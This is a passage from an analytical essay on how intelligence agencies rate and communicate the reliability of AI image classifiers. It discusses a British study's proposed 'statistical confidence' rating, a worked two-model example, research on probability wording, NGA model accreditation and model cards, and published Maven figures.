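3. They combine accuracy and consistency into one rating of "statistical confidence".
4. This rating helps them to choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and to write the statement that accompanies the Analytical Confidence Rating.

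The study gives no formula for the second or third step. Consistency matters because a model can get worse over time. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vela and others in which 91 percent of the machine-learning models examined did so, as new data became less like the training data. A model that passed a test two years ago may therefore deserve less trust than its test accuracy suggests.

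The argument for a single rating is that ministers have little time and may struggle with technical measures. One interviewee thought that a report had failed if reading it took any skill. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with the terms, statistics and graphs that scientists showed him. If ministers had to weigh precision against recall when reading an assessment, most would have to rely on whichever colleague understood the terms, as happened in the exercise.

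Intelligence analysts can already use a single Yardstick term to summarise dozens of reports of varying quality. Hughes and colleagues recommend a "layered approach", in which any reader can understand the assessment itself and a technical annex is available on request. Analysts remain responsible for examining the error rates and taking them into account.

### Two models with the same rating

An invented test shows what can go wrong. Two models each label 1,000 vehicles.

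| | Vehicles in the test | Labelled correctly by model A | Labelled correctly by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 700 | 665 | 680 |
| Tanks | 280 | 266 | 270 |
| Launchers | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950** | **950** |

Both models have an accuracy of 95 percent. If they get the same results every three months, they are also equally consistent, so both receive the same statistical confidence rating. But model B has never recognised a launcher. (Assume that neither model ever labels a truck or tank as a launcher.)

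Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a launcher is parked at a certain site. A model examines a clear image of every vehicle there and finds no launcher. If it is model A, which misses one launcher in 20, the odds that a launcher is present become 0.3 × 0.05 to 0.7, a probability of about 2 percent. If it is model B, which would have found no launcher whether or not one was there, the probability stays at 30 percent.

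Under the Yardstick, an analyst using model A should write that there is a "remote chance" of a launcher, while an analyst using model B should write that a launcher is "unlikely". A commander might move troops past the site in the first case but not in the second, yet the rating does not distinguish between them.

If one person carries out all four steps, the analyst will have seen the table and would notice the zero. But Hughes and colleagues say that agencies may use AI when they collect intelligence, and assessment bodies may use it when they analyse that intelligence. If the collecting agency runs the model and passes on only the rating, the analyst who writes the assessment cannot recover the figure for launchers.

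The rating also combines accuracy with consistency, although low accuracy and low consistency call for different responses. One model might be right 75 percent of the time all year, while another is right 95 percent of the time in summer and 55 percent in winter. Their average accuracy over the year is the same, but the second might get a somewhat lower rating because it is less consistent. An analyst who knew about the seasonal difference would still use the second model in summer and the first in winter.

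Another difficulty is that analysts need different information for the Yardstick and the Analytical Confidence Rating. How often the model's "launcher" labels have been right mainly affects likelihood, while the number of test images, where they came from and how closely they resemble the new image mainly affect confidence.

Suppose one model's "launcher" labels were right in 34 of 40 tests (85 percent) and another's in 7,500 of 10,000 (75 percent). A standard 95 percent interval for the first runs from about 71 to 93 percent, which overlaps both "likely" and "highly likely". For the second it runs from 74 to 76 percent. The first result therefore supports a higher probability than the second, but with less confidence. An analyst who merges accuracy and test quality into one middling rating, and uses it for both frameworks, loses this difference.

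The rating's name, "statistical confidence", is also unfortunate. Readers of British assessments may already see "confidence" used for both a classifier's score and PHIA's rating of an assessment's foundations. This name would add a third meaning, and it sounds like it refers to confidence intervals, which are different.

Most of the proposal's benefits do not depend on the merged rating. Analysts could take the Yardstick term from the model's record for the label in question, adjust it for other evidence, and base the confidence rating on how good and how relevant the tests were. If the model fails on something that matters to the reader's question, analysts need to add only one sentence: "The model does not recognise launchers, so we draw no conclusion from the fact that it found none."

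That sentence belongs in the main text. An annex available on request helps only readers who know to ask for it, and most officials in the exercise did not ask for technical detail.

### How readers understand the chosen words

Even a well-chosen term may mean something different to the reader than to the analyst. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases from intelligence reports. They agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others.

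Giving readers a key to probability terms helps less than one might expect. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from climate change reports, which use a scale much like the Yardstick. People who had the official definitions still took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. They interpreted the terms more accurately when the numerical range appeared beside the term in the sentence. An agency could easily do this in its assessments.

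In 2021, Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel, psychologists who work on intelligence analysis, went further and argued that agencies should state probabilities as numbers. Mandel also led a NATO research group, SAS-114, that compared the terms different countries use. Allies who share reports have a reason to want numbers, because "unlikely" covers a wider range of probabilities in an American assessment than in a British one.

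Many analysts fear that numerical probabilities would make decision-makers overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in 2017 in survey experiments that included national security professionals. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially if they were poor at estimating.

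The usual objection to numbers, that they imply too much precision, is weaker for a classifier with a test record. "Right in 34 of 40 tests on similar images" is a count, so it implies no more precision than the tests provide, and the reader can see that 40 is a small number. The objection applies again when the analyst combines that record with a rumour and a satellite image from last month, because the combined probability is a judgement.

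Readers may also want to know whether a model played any part. Participants in Hughes and colleagues' study generally thought that analysts need only disclose in a final assessment that they had used AI, and might not need to mention minor uses, such as checking a source. One worry was that describing the tool would lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and neglect other evidence. A sensible test would be whether the judgement would change if the model's output were wrong. If so, the reader needs to know about the model and its error rate.

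### Accreditation by the NGA

The value of a rating or written statement about a model depends on how well the model was tested. Some officials in the British exercise wanted a formal scheme for approving models. According to Hughes and colleagues, the British government at the time had no agreed minimum technical standards for models and no process for accrediting them. They proposed approval at two levels. A national programme would check that a model met basic requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that its developers had recorded its known biases. Each organisation would then decide whether the model suited a particular problem.

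The second level matters because a model that works well for one task can be useless for another. The missile recogniser, for instance, might well have passed a general test that used only oblique views.

A few months after the British study appeared, the NGA announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence). In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, says the scheme matters to him because a model that misidentifies an object could lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". He hoped the scheme would eventually give the whole Defense Department one standard.

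NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This evaluation can reveal important faults, such as test images that come from the same collection as the training images. But sound procedures do not guarantee a good model. A team could test model B properly, report honestly that it recognises no launchers, and still deserve approval for its methods.

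The NGA had accredited two models by May 2025, according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). It uses one in its part of Maven, and another intelligence organisation developed the second. Whitworth promised to keep accreditation quick and repeatable, unlike the burdensome security approvals that government software usually needs.

A year later the agency invited companies to take part. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process for validating their image models. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in winning contracts, because the agency would regard those models as ready for operational use. This gives developers a strong reason to submit to testing, but also a reason to tune their models to the test, so the agency would need to keep its test images secret and replace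 them regularly.

Maven's development cycles also used to last about ninety days. If developers still work at that pace, a newer version may replace a model by the time the agency has finished evaluating it. Retraining can improve average accuracy while making a model worse on a rare class, so approval of one version is weak evidence that the next is reliable. The agency could run a fixed set of tests on every new version and repeat the full evaluation only if the results for any class fall.

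### What a model card can add

Whitworth said that the agency developed criteria for an "NGA model card" while preparing the scheme. A model card is a short standard document that accompanies a model and describes its intended use, the data its developers used to train and test it, and how well it performed. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 paper.

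Their most useful recommendation for intelligence work is to report results separately for different groups and conditions, including different cameras and environments. A card for model B would then have a zero in its row for launchers, and the missile recogniser's card would have shown that nobody had tested the recogniser on near-vertical views. Hughes and colleagues also list model cards, which record training data, intended use and possible limitations, among the ways to build trust.

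A card's completeness depends on what its authors disclose. Brett Markham, the NGA's deputy director, said at the conference covered by SpaceNews that his agency has "neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier AI models from scratch". It therefore depends on companies, which may not want to disclose their training data. Without that information, evaluators cannot tell whether a test image resembles something the model was trained on, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

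Cards describe a model in general, but an analyst has to judge a single detection, and the agency is asking for some information at that level too. MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection* describes a 2026 call for technology to find changes in the landscape for the agency's maps. The agency wants each reported change to come with its location, date, source, extent and confidence score, in an open format that other software can read.

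This would prevent one of the losses that may occur in Maven, where a detection's score can disappear once the detection becomes a symbol on a map. But the same score from two companies' models can mean different things, so the agency would have to test each model's calibration itself and attach the result, or convert the scores to a common scale. Some of the agency's plans are secret. Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*, reports another request to industry, linked to the accreditation effort, whose details only companies with top-secret clearance can read.

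### Testing elsewhere in the Pentagon

While the NGA was building its scheme, the Pentagon reduced another source of independent testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing systems that use AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. He argued that the armed services' own testers duplicated much of its work.

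In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that counted testing and certification rules among the possible obstacles to rapid deployment. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by legislation. As far as is publicly known, no law requires NGA accreditation, so a commander in a hurry might be able to do without it.

The argument for speed has some merit, since a model helps nobody while it sits in evaluation for a year, and soldiers may use something worse in the meantime. But a short test on the right images would have been enough to show that the missile recogniser was unreliable. Speed and testing therefore conflict less than they seem to, provided someone independent has the staff to choose the images and the authority to stop a model that fails.

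### Recommendations adopted and figures published

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. Besides the layered approach and the accreditation programme, they recommended that PHIA write guidance on how to describe AI's limitations and when to mention its use. They also recommended an assessment of analysts' training needs, basic training for decision-makers, and short optional expert briefings before important decisions.

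Outsiders cannot easily establish how many of these Britain has adopted. PHIA's 2025 guide to uncertainty keeps the Yardstick and the Analytical Confidence Rating as its two frameworks and does not add "statistical confidence" as a third. PHIA may have given analysts separate, unpublished guidance on AI. Because their report was unclassified, Hughes and colleagues could not discuss how far British assessment bodies already used AI.

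The nearest public equivalents are American, although nothing suggests that the British study prompted them. Besides accreditation, the NGA set up a course on responsible AI for people who build or use its models, with pilot classes in April and May 2024. Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*, reports that the agency now requires all new staff to have AI skills and existing staff to be trained. It also introduced a standard disclosure for intelligence products that AI generates. Readers learn from the disclosure that a model was involved, but not necessarily how often it is wrong.

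Training has to go beyond a brief introduction. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with aircraft, people who knew a moderate amount about AI changed their answers after its advice more often than people who knew very little. The basic briefings that Hughes and colleagues recommend for ministers could have the same effect if they explain what AI can do but don't show examples of its confident mistakes. The expert briefing before a decision seems more promising, because the expert can explain how the particular model fails.

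The agency publishes many figures about Maven. It had 20,000 active users in May 2025 and over 30,000 by March 2026, according to Markham's testimony to Congress, *National Security Space Programs* (2026). Military commands told the agency that Maven had cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by up to 80 percent in some cases. Automated tools for tasks such as finding changes between images now do about 30 percent of basic analytic work.

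None of these figures measures how often the detections are right. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that, after improvements, Maven's models match or exceed human accuracy in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no numbers. That claim is hard to compare with the 2024 Bloomberg report, in which analysts did much better than Maven. Both could be true if the models have since improved or if the agency tested them on different images.

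In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models reach a conclusion, and reported that their delays had fallen by 80 percent. Speed matters when a launcher may drive away, but two models could be equally fast even if only one of them can find the launcher.

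There is good reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy who knew that a model fails in snow, or on one type of launcher, could exploit the weakness. Publishing an overall precision for common vehicles would reveal much less. Whitworth put the number of detections at millions a day. Each million would include 10,000 wrong detections at 99 percent precision and 100,000 at 90 percent, and outsiders cannot tell from the published figures which is closer to the truth.
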